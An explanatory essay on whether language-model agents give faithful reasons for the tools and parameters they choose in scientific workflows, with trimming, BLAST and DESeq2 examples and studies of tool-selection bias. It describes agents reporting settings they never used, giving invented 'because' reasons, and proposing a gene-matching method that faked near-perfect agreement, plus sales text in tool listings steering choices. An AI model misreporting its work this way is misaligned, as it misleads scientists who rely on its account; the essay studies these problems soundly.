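# Whether language models can explain their choice of tools and parameters in scientific workflows, and why it matters for reproducibility

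## What a workflow records and what an explanation adds

A scientific workflow is a sequence of computational steps that turns data into a result. Each step runs a piece of software, called a tool, with particular settings, called parameters. Biologists use workflows to turn the raw output of a sequencing machine into a list of active genes, and astronomers and climate scientists use workflows too. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write and run workflows, choosing the tools and parameters as they go. A model will give a reason for a choice when asked, but even a good reason may have nothing to do with how the model made the choice. This matters to other scientists, who have to check the result and build on it.

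The question arose as models went from explaining workflows that experts had written to writing whole workflows from a prompt. In *A qualitative assessment of using ChatGPT as large language model for scientific workflow development*, Sänger, De Mecquenem and colleagues (2024) found ChatGPT strongest at the first task. In *From Prompt to Pipeline*, Alam and Roy (2025) remarked that the text around generated workflows often did little to explain the choice of tools or parameters.

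### Tools, parameters and defaults

A graph can represent most workflows, with a task at each node and an arrow from each task to any task that uses its output. A common example in biology compares gene activity between two groups of samples. Separate programs check the quality of the sequencing data, trim off the unreliable parts, match the rest to a reference genome, count the matches for each gene and compare the counts. Sänger and colleagues point out that the person who assembles the workflow has usually not written those programs, and that the people who use it often know little about how it works inside.

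Every program has parameters, and most parameters have a default, the value the program uses when nobody sets one. Trimming is a convenient example because it depends so much on one number. A sequencing machine produces reads, which are short strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and gives each letter (or "base") a Phred score, Q = −10 log₁₀ p, where p is the estimated probability that the base is wrong. A score of 20 means a 1% chance of error, and a score of 30 means 0.1%. Scores tend to fall towards the end of a read. The machine reads many copies of a DNA fragment at once, and according to *Trimming of sequence reads alters RNA-Seq gene expression estimates*, the copies gradually drift out of step.

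Trim Galore is a program that cuts off the low-quality ends of sequencing reads. Its default cutoff is a quality score of 20, according to *Quality trimming*, a page of the program's documentation. Starting from the far end of the read, the program adds up how far each base falls below 20, subtracts the excess when a base scores above 20, and cuts where the total peaks. For example, if a read's last six scores are 35, 34, 12, 25, 10 and 8, the running totals from the end are 12, 22, 17, 25, 11 and −4, so the program removes the last four bases, including the one that scored 25. A low-scoring base further in stays if the bases after it are good.

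Another popular program, fastp, also has an option called -q, but it does something different. It sets the score at which a base counts as acceptable when the program filters reads, and Ubuntu's manual page for fastp gives its default as 15. The same manual gives 20 as the default for fastp's separate trimming options, which average the scores over a small window of bases. The phrase "default quality settings" in a methods section is therefore nearly useless unless the section also names the program and the option.

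### What the software keeps, and where an agent comes in

Few scientists run all these programs by hand. Hundreds of workflow systems can run the steps in order, spread the work over many computers and record what happened. Galaxy, one of the most popular in biology, works through a web browser, where the user picks tools from a menu and fills in their parameters on forms. *Galaxy for accessible, reproducible, and collaborative data analyses* (Afgan, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 11,000 tools and more than 650,000 registered users. Galaxy keeps each analysis as a "history" that the user can reopen, and it can export a completed run in standard formats for others to inspect.

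Nextflow suits people who would rather write a script. The script consists of processes, each typically wrapping one program, and channels that carry data between them. According to *Software engineering for reproducible pipeline development in bioinformatics*, Nextflow runs each task in its own directory and identifies it by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the task's inputs and code. Changing the trimming cutoff in the code from 20 to 25 therefore changes the hash, so the two runs can be told apart.

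Such systems produce a run record, also called provenance, which logs what the computer executed, with the inputs, tool versions, parameter values and outputs. Individual tools add to this record. Trim Galore, for instance, writes the cutoff into a report on every run. A run record differs from a description of the workflow. *A Terminology for Scientific Workflow Systems* (Suter, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes abstract descriptions, which give the logical structure of the tasks and generally leave the parameter values open, from concrete ones, which fix every parameter and can run as they stand. An abstract workflow with a step called "trim reads" is easy to reuse in different laboratories because it doesn't specify the cutoff. The cutoff has to be chosen later, and a language model may now make that choice.

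A language model can write a workflow as text or carry it out as an agent. In the first case, the model writes a script, for example in Nextflow, and a person reads, corrects and runs it. The model need never see the data. An agent is a language model that calls tools, reads their output and decides what to do next. Each tool call is a piece of structured text in which the model names a tool and gives its parameter values. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the output as text, and the model then writes its next call.

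Workflow systems could already accommodate something like this. Suter and colleagues describe systems that pause mid-run so that the user or an automated decision process can rerun tasks or change their configuration. Afgan and colleagues plan to integrate Galaxy more closely with Galaxy-MCP, a project that lets outside AI programs operate the platform, and they want to keep the automated help clearly separate from the reproducible computation.

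Checking an agent's work differs considerably from checking a script's. A script can have all its settings in one place before anything runs, while an agent chooses them one at a time, each perhaps in response to the last output. The agent may also try and abandon several settings before a call succeeds.

### Three questions about the number 20

Suppose a researcher gives an agent a folder of reads and asks which genes a drug switches on. The agent runs a quality check, then calls Trim Galore with a quality cutoff of 20. In its summary it writes, "I trimmed the reads at quality 20 because the quality plot showed a drop towards the ends."

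The run record shows whether the tool actually ran at 20. Trim Galore's report gives the value used, so nobody needs to consult the agent.

Deciding whether 20 is right for these data requires a justification, meaning a reason why a choice is right for the data and the question, regardless of who or what made it. A statistician who has never heard of the agent could supply one, perhaps starting from the observation in *An Extensive Evaluation of Read Trimming Effects on Illumina NGS Data Analysis* that any cutoff trades the amount of data kept against its reliability, with the best results at cutoffs between 20 and 30. But this general rule does not fully settle the choice for this folder, because raising the threshold does not have the same effect on every data set, according to *UrQt*. The purpose of the analysis also matters. Trimming makes very little difference when looking for single-letter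 differences between bacterial genomes, judging by the title of *Read trimming has minimal effect on bacterial SNP-calling accuracy*.

The cause of the model's choice of 20 could lie in the prompt, the model or the earlier steps. The model may have responded to the quality plot or to an old script in the folder that contained a 20, or the number may be common in the scripts it was trained on. The trimming report doesn't show which of these caused the choice, and the statistician can't tell either.

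One of these answers can easily be right while another is wrong. Suppose the reads come from a NovaSeq, a sequencing machine that tells the four bases apart with only two colours. It counts the absence of any signal as a G, so where a read fades out, it reports a string of Gs with high quality scores. Ordinary trimming at a quality score of 20 can leave these Gs in place. Trim Galore has a separate option for these machines, which the user must switch on. Without it, the log would accurately record the wrong choice, and the 20 wouldn't reveal the mistake because the correct command could also contain it.

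Suppose instead that the reads come from an older four-colour machine, where ordinary trimming at 20 is a sound choice. Trim Galore is missing from the server, so the agent runs fastp without setting a quality value, but still reports a cutoff of 20. With no value set, fastp filters the reads at its default of 15, which corresponds to an error probability of about 3%. The reasons for trimming at 20 are still sound, but they don't explain how these reads were processed.

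Or suppose that the right program ran with a cutoff of 20, which suited the data, but the model had copied the number from the old script. It would have written 20 even if the plot had shown flawless reads. A reviewer who checked the cutoff against the log and the quality plot against the data would find both correct. The "because" in the agent's summary would still be false, since the plot did not affect the choice.

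An agent that writes "I used 20 because it is the default" may be accurately reporting the cause of its choice, but being the default doesn't justify the value for NovaSeq reads. The explanation also doesn't guarantee that the tool ran at 20, since a configuration file could have overridden the value after the agent wrote its call.

Even when the log is accurate and the choice is sound, the cause of the choice matters, mainly because the agent will choose again. An agent that responds to the quality plot might notice when the next folder is different, but one that copies old scripts will use 20 there too.

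Better logging helps with this only up to a point. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, observes that a record of task B following task A does not explain why B ran and not C. Containers, which package a tool with the software it depends on, can fix which version of Trim Galore runs, but they leave out the decisions made during the run. Alnasir wants workflows to record such decisions explicitly, with the model's version, the exact input it received and the rule that turned its output into an action. In the trimming example, that record would show that the model's input included both the quality plot and the old script, but not which of them led to the 20.

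### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. A faithful explanation of a tool or parameter choice therefore names the real causes of that choice. The agent's remark about the quality plot is equally plausible whether the plot or the old script led the agent to choose the number, but it is faithful only if the plot did.

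Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations. If they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility instead. Expertise in the subject does not solve this problem. A bioinformatician can recognise that falling quality is a good reason to trim, but that is knowledge about sequencing, not about the model.

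Usefulness is also a poor guide to whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with the system's help because the nicer-looking highlights would point them to the correct answers, but the highlights would show nothing about how the model reached those answers.

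Checking explanations for consistency provides a little more evidence of whether they are faithful. By their account, many tests of faithfulness assume that similar inputs and outputs should come with similar explanations. If the agent trims two nearly identical batches of reads at 20, but cites the quality plot for one and the laboratory's protocol for the other, that assumption implies that something is wrong with its explanations. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, since a model can repeat the same false reason every time.

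Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation only approximates what the model did, so it loses information, and a critic will always find some case where it is unfaithful. They would rather ask how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. This seems sensible for workflows, where an agent might give a fairly faithful explanation of its choice of program but a barely faithful one of its cutoffs.

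### Reproducibility, replicability and robustness

How much this matters to other scientists depends on what they want to do with the result. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data, code and settings. Replicability means getting a consistent result from new data that bear on the same question. Both definitions follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) lists robustness alongside these terms. Robustness means getting a consistent result from the same data under other defensible analysis choices.

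Not everyone uses the words this way. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) found different groups using them "in utter contradiction with each other". The ACM, a large society of computer scientists, used to define "reproduced" and "replicated" roughly the other way round, and swapped the definitions in its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) to match other fields. According to The Turing Way, an online handbook on research practice, microbiologists and immunologists tend to follow the old ACM usage, while political scientists and economists use the words interchangeably. The Center for Open Science acknowledges that some of its own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication.

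In the drug example, a second laboratory that wants to reproduce the list of genes takes the same reads and runs the same version of Trim Galore with the same setting of 20. It needs the run record to do this, but arguably not the reasons for the choices in it. Even the record is often hard to get. The National Academies note that researchers make many decisions about parameters during a study that can affect the results, and that most scientists do not use the tools that would record these decisions.

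To test robustness, an analyst reruns the comparison at 25, at 30 and perhaps with no trimming, and checks whether the same genes appear in the results. The analyst cannot tell from the log alone which of these alternatives are defensible, because that depends on what the trimming was for.

A replication starts from new samples and may well use a different machine. A laboratory with a NovaSeq and only the original log would copy the ordinary cutoff of 20 and leave the false Gs in its data. If it also knew that the cutoff was meant to remove unreliable bases from the ends of the reads, it would have reason to check whether the same command still did that.

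## How a model picks a tool

An agent must choose a trimming program before it can set a quality cutoff, and it seldom chooses from every program that exists. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The model works out what the user wants, a search program retrieves a short list of tools that might be suitable, and the model picks one and writes the call. Ordinary software then runs the tool, and the model turns the output into an answer. Each stage can affect the choice, but the explanation at the end may omit all of them.

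### From the request to the call

ToolUniverse (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a scientific system that gives language models access to databases, prediction models and analysis software. It had 2,777 tools in July 2026 and can search them in three ways. A keyword search compares the words of the request with those of each tool's description, giving more weight to rare words and a bonus to matches in the tool's name. An embedding search turns the request and the descriptions into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent meaning, and returns the tools whose vectors are most similar to the request's. In the third method, a language model reads a set of descriptions and suggests the tools that fit.

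Which tool a model picks depends on how somebody described the tools. If the request mentions "read trimming", a keyword search may rank a program described in those words above an equally good one described as a "FASTQ preprocessor" (FASTQ is the usual file format for sequencing reads). The agent could later give sound reasons for using the first program without explaining why it never considered the second.

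The names, descriptions and parameters of the short-listed tools then go into the model's prompt. The order in which the tools are listed may also influence the model's choice, and so may what the model learned about them in training.

The model writes its call one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

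pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. T is the "temperature", a setting that the model's developer or user can usually change. If each tool's name were a single token, a model might give one tool a probability of 60% and the only other tool 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the same scores would give the first tool 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. At 0, the software takes the token with the highest score, so it always picks the first tool. A low temperature can therefore make a slight preference look like a firm judgement, even though the setting has nothing to do with the tools or the data.

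Finally, software executes the call. ToolUniverse first checks that the parameter values have the right types, and if anything fails, it returns an error message so that the model can revise its request. The revised request may well name a different tool. In the earlier example, the agent switched to fastp because Trim Galore was missing from the server, which is a good reason to switch but not evidence about which program is better.

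Sometimes the system selects a tool before the model compares any. ToolUniverse also has more than 130 "skills", ready-made workflows that a user can start with a plain request. In an example from Gao and colleagues, much like the drug experiment, a user asks for a comparison of gene activity in airway cells from four donors, with and without the steroid dexamethasone. The request names no software. The platform routes it to a skill whose name includes DESeq2, a popular statistics package, and DESeq2 finds 4,028 genes whose activity differs. The skill's description also mentions two rival packages, edgeR and limma-voom. A model asked to explain the use of DESeq2 could easily find statistical arguments for it, but the routing was probably the main reason it was used.

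### Tools that never reach the model

A model can't consider a tool that the search left out, unless it recalls the tool from training. Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't reveal much either, because nothing in its prompt would show that the tool was available.

Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, evaluated searches for requests that need several tools using "completeness at k", the share of requests for which every required tool is among the first k results. This is much stricter than the average share of required tools found. If an analysis needs programs for trimming, matching and counting reads, and the search finds only the first two, it has found two thirds of the tools, but the request counts as incomplete.

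Zhang tested search methods on 345 requests to AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps with 456 functions. Half of the requests needed six functions or more. Two ordinary embedding searches returned every function needed in their top 16 results for only 2% and 6% of requests. The best method, which was trained on labelled requests for the same apps, did so for 33%.

Zhang then gave an agent 60 of these tasks, along with the top 16 results of the best method. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks where the results included every function it needed, and on 2 of the 39 where some were missing. When it got exactly the functions it needed, it succeeded on 26 of those 39, so although these tasks may have been harder, that can't be the main reason for the difference.

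In AppWorld, a missing function usually stops the agent, so somebody will notice. Scientific software more often has substitutes, so an agent that never sees the best program for a job may finish with the second best, and the result will look normal.

*TheMCPCompany* (2025) examines 24 office tasks that GPT-4.1 failed when it had to search for tools but completed when it was given the right ones. The model used the wrong tools in eight of these tasks, and it stopped to report that it hadn't found the right ones in only three. In most of the rest, it had the right tools but didn't follow the instructions closely enough. This is a small sample from an old model, but using the wrong tool without comment was not rare.

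### Five tools for the same job

Once the candidates are in the prompt, it is hard to tell whether a model chose one for a good reason, because tools usually differ in quality. Blankenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by using tools that were equivalent in every way that mattered. They formed ten groups of five web services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. The services in each group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or turning an address into map coordinates. For each group, they prepared 100 requests that any of the five could handle.

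The researchers tested seven models. Each model wrote brief reasoning and then made at most one call. Every request ran five times, with the list of services rotated so that each service came first once. This gave 500 runs per group, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times.

If a group has K tools and the model picks tool i a fraction Pᵢ of the time, the bias score is the total variation distance between the model's choices and equal shares:

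δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

For example, if a model picks five tools 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time, the first is 0.4 above its equal share of 0.2 and the others are each 0.1 below it. The score is ½(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the calls would have to go to other tools to make the shares equal. With five tools, the score ranges from 0, when the shares are equal, to 0.8, when one tool gets every call.

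The same formula works for positions in the list. Thanks to the rotation, a model that always takes the first tool will pick all five equally often, so it scores 0 for tools and 0.8 for positions. A model that always picks the same service gets the reverse. Blankenstein and colleagues report both scores and their average:

| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards list positions | Average |
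|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

These biases are large. A program that always picked the first tool listed would average 0.4, only a little more than the two highest scores in the table. Current models may be less biased, since all seven models tested are now well behind the best and larger versions of Qwen3 were less biased than smaller ones. Making GPT-3.5's choices more random by raising the temperature from 0 to 2 only lowered its average from 0.350 to 0.285.

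Position tended to matter most in groups where the model had no clear favourite. Where it did have one, it sometimes called that service ten times as often as an equivalent service. Five of the seven models also tended to choose the same services, so when a researcher checks an agent's choice by asking a second model, the two may agree because they share a bias.

The researchers looked for causes by changing the text about each tool but not the tool itself. They measured the effect with the same kind of distance, between the model's choices before and after the change. Replacing all the descriptions and parameter descriptions with random text moved Gemini's choices by 0.45 on average. Scrambling only the favourite tool's description moved them by 0.42, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved them by 0.34. Changing the names had smaller and less consistent effects.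 The effects also varied a lot between groups. Swapping the descriptions reversed the two tools' popularity in one group but made hardly any difference in another.

Gemini's choices became more lopsided when the tool descriptions were gibberish, and they remained lopsided when the names were scrambled too. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models sometimes fall back on preferences that don't correspond to any reason a person would recognise. A faithful explanation of such a choice would probably sound implausible.

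Training may be one source of these preferences. The researchers continued training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text about a single language-identification service. The service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% a third of the way through this training and ended at 12.8%. So exposure alone can increase a model's preference for a tool, although this service still received less than the 20% it would get if calls were split equally.

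They also tried to predict each service's popularity from seven features, including its age, the length of its description and how closely the description matched the requests. The match with the requests was the best predictor. But a linear model using all seven features accounted for only 14% of the variation in popularity for GPT-4.1 mini, and 39% for ToolLLaMA, the highest figure. Even these figures are probably too high. With only 50 services, seven features of random noise would account for about 14% on average if the linear model is scored on the data used to fit it, so the real features may explain none of the variation for GPT-4.1 mini.

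### Praise and list order

People who write tool descriptions often want others to use the tools. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested whether sales language works on models. In each trial, a small OpenAI model (GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini) received a request and two tool listings, and had to call one of the tools. Both listings gave the same core description of what the tool did, but one could also include praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", or a checkable specification, such as the resolution of the forecast. Wang ran every trial with the listings in both orders, at a temperature of 0.

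Four kinds of praise together raised the tool's share of picks from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. A checkable specification did no better than a single superlative. Order mattered even more when the listings were identical, with both models picking the first tool about 86% of the time. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second tool more often in an earlier, exploratory experiment.

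A preference between two equally good tools does little harm, so Wang also praised tools that could not do the job. Neither model ever chose one that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's limit was too low, such as 3 recipients for an email to 120 people, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%. In the worst case, with a 300 MB file and tools limited to 5 MB and 2 GB, nano chose the 5 MB tool 80% of the time with praise and 50% without it. Mini was more robust, going from 0% to 21% on the two kinds of task Wang tried.

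Putting the limits in structured fields, without sales text, raised nano's correct picks from 49% to 88%. But nano already got 84% right from ordinary prose without praise, so the fields seem to have helped mainly by countering the praise. For mini, the gain came from removing the sales text, and the fields made no clear difference. A warning in the instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one of five models.

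The evidence that praise can cause a model to choose a tool is good, because the listings were otherwise matched and Wang fixed the main hypotheses in advance. The combined praise also worked on three kinds of task that Wang had held back until the end, although no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect there. The effect sizes are less certain. The main studies cover two small models and lists of only two tools, and the results are provisional until independent raters have checked that the praise contains no factual claims. Wang also separated numerical limits from the others only after seeing the data, and both the rise from 16% to 51% and the gain from 49% to 88% depend on that split.

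Developers of scientific software also often call their tools "fast", "robust" or "state of the art", and a model may read those words alongside the information that should determine its choice.

### Packages in generated code

A model that writes a script may have no short list of tools. It can import any package it learned about in training, so that training largely replaces the search program in narrowing the options.

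*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave each of eight models 525 Python tasks without naming any packages. All eight used the same three most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for graphs. NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. None of the models used Polars, a newer alternative to pandas.

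Each model used only 32 to 39 packages in total. Twist and colleagues find this telling, but the reference solutions used just 34, which makes the small number less striking. The models' heavy use of NumPy is better evidence of a habit. The prompt told the models to use an external package, which might have encouraged them to add one needlessly, but other wordings gave similar results.

Agents working on existing software seem to behave differently. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) looked at 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to real projects. The agents used a wide range of packages but added a new one to the project in only 1.3% of cases, probably because the developers had already made most of the choices.

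*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) provides some more direct evidence for this. It tested four recent agents on six coding conventions, such as whether an identifier should be a whole number. With no example to follow, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. These conventions were matters of style, and following existing code on style is usually sensible. But if agents treat analysis packages the same way, an old script in the folder could determine which statistical method they use, just as it might supply the cutoff of 20 in the trimming example.

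A model may also avoid packages altogether. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended requests, mostly about building web software. Its most common single choice overall was to write its own code, which it did in 12 of the 20 categories. In a scientific workflow, this would leave no package name or version to look up, so a reader would have to work out the method from the code.

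Naming a tool in the request doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. According to *The Invisible Hand* (2025), models writing code favour certain providers, including Google, and sometimes replace a service already used in the user's code with one from a favoured provider.

### Scientific tools are not interchangeable

Scientific tools for the same task can make different assumptions about the data and give different answers, whereas interchangeable web services, such as two weather services that return the same forecast, differ only in price and speed. For example, the statistics packages DESeq2 and edgeR both take a table of counts and report which genes differ between groups of samples, but they adjust for differences between samples and estimate each gene's natural variability in different ways.

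*Tool Choice Matters* (2026) compares the packages DESeq2 and edgeR. DESeq2 often produced a longer list of genes, especially with few samples. The genes that only edgeR consistently found were better predictors in data sets held back from the analysis. The packages largely agreed on which biological processes were involved. A researcher looking for candidates to follow up might reasonably prefer DESeq2, while one who needs a short list that will hold up in other data sets might prefer edgeR.

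Equal shares are the wrong standard for scientific tools. A model that chose DESeq2 for 90% of small experiments would get a high score on Blankenstein's measure, but there might be good reasons for that choice. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of how agents choose packages, does not use equal shares as its baseline because the candidates are rarely equally suitable. The plan is to measure how often agents pick the most popular package, and whether that package stays the same across agents and programming languages. These measurements would show whether agents habitually favor a package, but not whether it is a bad choice.

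The remedy in *BiasBusters* doesn't suit scientific workflows either. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model discard the tools that couldn't do the job, then picked at random from the rest. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the average bias from 0.380 to 0.094. The method divides calls fairly between weather services, and the cause of each choice is known. But if it were used to choose between DESeq2 and edgeR, the list of genes would depend on a random choice.

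The method used in these experiments would also work for scientific packages, though none of them tried it there. A counterfactual test changes one thing, keeps the rest the same and checks whether the model's choice changes. A researcher could swap the descriptions of DESeq2 and edgeR, or list them in the other order, without touching the data. If the model then switched packages, the wording or the order would be a cause of its choice, regardless of which package was better. The effect might be smaller than with web services, because models have read a great deal about DESeq2 and perhaps very little about an obscure weather service.

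The experiments show that descriptions, list order and extra training can each change which tool a model picks, at least for the models and tasks tested. They did not test whether the models would have named these causes. The models in *BiasBusters* wrote some reasoning before each call. *BiasBusters* leaves a systematic analysis of that reasoning for later, noting only that the models often gave no explicit reason for picking a particular tool. Wang also planned to examine reasoning, but that part of the study needed a different model and was never run.

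Twist and colleagues came closest to testing whether models can explain their choice of tools. They asked eight models to list the best programming languages for five projects that called for speed or close control of the machine, and compared the answers with the code the same models wrote. The top recommendation matched the language a model used most in only 7 of 40 cases, and the models often wrote Python without having recommended it highly. This shows that a model's stated opinion of a tool is a poor guide to what it will use. But the models gave their recommendations in separate conversations, and the researchers didn't ask them why they had written Python.

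## How parameter values get set

After picking a trimming program, an agent either chooses a quality cutoff or leaves it at the default. It might repeat a number from tutorials it saw in training, copy one from documentation it has just looked up, compute one from the data, or change one because the last attempt crashed. Each case calls for a different explanation, but the agent can give the same textbook reason in all of them.

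### Where the number comes from

Accepting a default may involve no decision. A faithful explanation would include the fact that the model left the parameter alone and would identify the default, which can be hard. BLAST is a program that searches a database for sequences resembling a query. Its word size setting is the length of the exact match it must find before it examines a sequence more closely. The *BLAST Command Line Applications User Manual* (2008), from NCBI, the US government centre that maintains BLAST, lists the default word sizes for DNA searches as 28 letters in the mode for very similar sequences, 11 in the modes for comparing species and 7 in the mode for short queries. An agent that switches modes can therefore change the word size without specifying it. If asked about the 28, the agent could correctly reply that long words speed up searches for near-identical sequences.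 That may be why the developers chose 28, but the agent might never have considered it.

A tool's defaults can also depend on where it runs. By default, BLAST returns up to 500 matches on the command line but only up to 100 on NCBI's website. Peter Cock's *BLAST max-target-seq meets metabarcoding* (2024) describes a search in which the lower limit hid perfect matches.

Values that a model remembers from training are hard to trace, but comparing models gives a clue. In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, Baker, Cain and colleagues (2026) asked 30 agents to plan a reanalysis of gene activity in the bacterium *Bacillus cereus*. Ten agents each ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison of interest involved only 5 of the study's 19 samples, and the original paper didn't say whether its statistical model had used the other 14. All ten Claude agents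 planned to use all 19 samples, while the GPT-6 agents planned to use just the five. The instructions were identical, so the difference must come from the models or from the software around them, which gave them different kinds of web access. Both choices have respectable statistical arguments behind them, and an agent could give one of these arguments without revealing that it would have made the same choice almost every time.

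When one Claude agent ran the analysis, it used five samples after all, probably only because the researchers had told it to download those five.

Copying from documentation is easier to explain, because a faithful account only has to name the page. But tutorial writers often choose values and files that run quickly. Baker and colleagues found an example in a demonstration of Paper2Agent, a system that turns the software behind a paper into an agent. Its developers had asked it to follow the tutorial for a program that predicts the activity of genes nobody measured in a slice of tissue. The program needs a reference set of cells, and the tutorial supplied 1,000, although the full set the developers cited had 5,613. For the gene in the demonstration, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.09 with the tutorial's cells and 0.26 with the full set. The program's need for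 reference cells to infer the missing genes is a good reason for using either file, so it doesn't explain the choice between them. Saying that the file came from the tutorial would have been less impressive but much more useful to a reader.

When a value comes from the data, a faithful explanation can give the calculation, and anybody can repeat it. Some sample preparation methods preserve which of DNA's two strands a read came from and others don't, so a read-counting program must be given the data's "strandedness". In a reanalysis of data from a mould, Baker and colleagues counted the reads in each direction. The ratio of the two counts was between 0.979 and 1.007 in the ten samples they checked, as expected for unstranded data. They report this as a check on the setting, so it justifies the value whether or not it was the original reason for choosing it.

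Parameter values can also be chosen to reproduce a known result. A study of mosquitoes counted regions of open DNA that appeared in both of two repeat samples, and stated that two regions matched if each overlapped the other by at least 51%. When Baker and colleagues applied this rule, they got 3.3% fewer regions than the published total for the midgut and 16.1% fewer for the salivary glands. They then fitted a new rule, under which one region had to cover at least 85.1% of the other, and came within 4.1% and 1.4% of the published totals. They call this threshold empirical. A model that saw only the finished workflow could easily defend 85.1% as a strict standard that excludes unreliable regions, although it was chosen because it gave roughly the right totals. The original study may well have used a different rule, since fitting each tissue separately gave 88.4% for one and 82.1% for the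 other.

Parameter changes made after an error message may be the easiest to misexplain. Single-cell analysts usually discard dying cells, which have an unusually large share of reads from mitochondrial genes. Standard tools recognise these genes by a prefix in their names, such as "MT-". In the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, however, mitochondrial genes have the same kind of identifier as other genes. Baker and colleagues report that the prefix "ND" matched nothing and crashed the tool, while an empty prefix matched every gene, which would make every cell look as if it were dying. The solution was to add "MT_" to the names of the 38 mitochondrial genes. A textbook explanation of the final setting would be that mitochondrial gene names start with MT, which omits that these names do so only because somebody changed them after a crash.

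A model probably gives textbook reasons for its settings because those are the most common in its training data. In methods sections, researchers justify settings scientifically and rarely say that they copied a number or tried values until one worked. If the tutorial or error message behind a value is no longer in the model's prompt, the model also has no record of how it chose that value.

### What a tool definition can check

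Galaxy has a machine-readable definition of every tool, which lists its parameters, the type of value each one takes and, where relevant, the permitted options. Baker and colleagues had agents operate Galaxy through Galaxy-MCP, which checks each call against these definitions, so an agent can't invent an option or enter a word where the tool needs a number. Another program can check a whole workflow before it runs, including whether each step can accept the previous step's output. In the *Bacillus* reanalysis, Galaxy's workflow editor flagged an incompatible connection between two steps, and the agent rebuilt that part of the workflow.

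Models sometimes propose values that the software cannot use. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to pick genes from a list of about 8,000. Of the genes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed, 45.3% were not on the list, compared with 9.1% for its successor, Sonnet 4.6. They were real genes, often from a relevant family, so the model could have given biological reasons for proposing them. But the software replaced them with randomly chosen genes, which those reasons would not explain. In a typical run with the older model, these replacements made up 39% to 50% of the genes tested.

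Checking a value against its definition doesn't show whether it suits the data. Four of the ten Gemini plans for the *Bacillus* study reversed the strandedness, which makes a program miss or miscount gene activity, but "reverse" is a valid setting. Another Gemini plan labelled the accession number of a *Salmonella* genome as *Bacillus cereus*. The number was genuine, so it would have passed a format check. These agents had no access to Galaxy, but checking the type of each value would not have caught either error.

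An impressive result can come from unsound choices. In *Standardizing RNA-seq Analysis of Fungal Pathogens Using BRC-Analytics and Agentic AI*, Nekrutenko, Callan and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Code to compare their results for a fungus with published ones that used older gene names. The agent first proposed matching each old name to the gene with the most similar change in activity. Pairing genes by similarity guaranteed an almost perfect agreement (R² = 0.9996), but only 2 of the 203 pairs were correct. Matching them through official records of the old names, which the agent also suggested, gave an R² of 0.94.

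### A popular reason that was wrong

The BLAST option max_target_seqs shows how a mistaken belief about what a setting does can spread. NCBI's manual describes the option as the "number of aligned sequences to keep", and many researchers assumed that a value of 1 would return the best match. In *Misunderstood parameter of NCBI BLAST impacts the correctness of bioinformatics workflows*, Shah, Nute and colleagues (2019) quoted a paper that gave this as the reason for using 1. They argued that BLAST returns the first match that is good enough, so the result can depend on the order of sequences in the database.

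According to Cock's *BLAST max alignment limits repartee* (2018), a user had already reported the option as a bug in 2015, and NCBI had replied that it was a feature but conceded that the documentation could be better.

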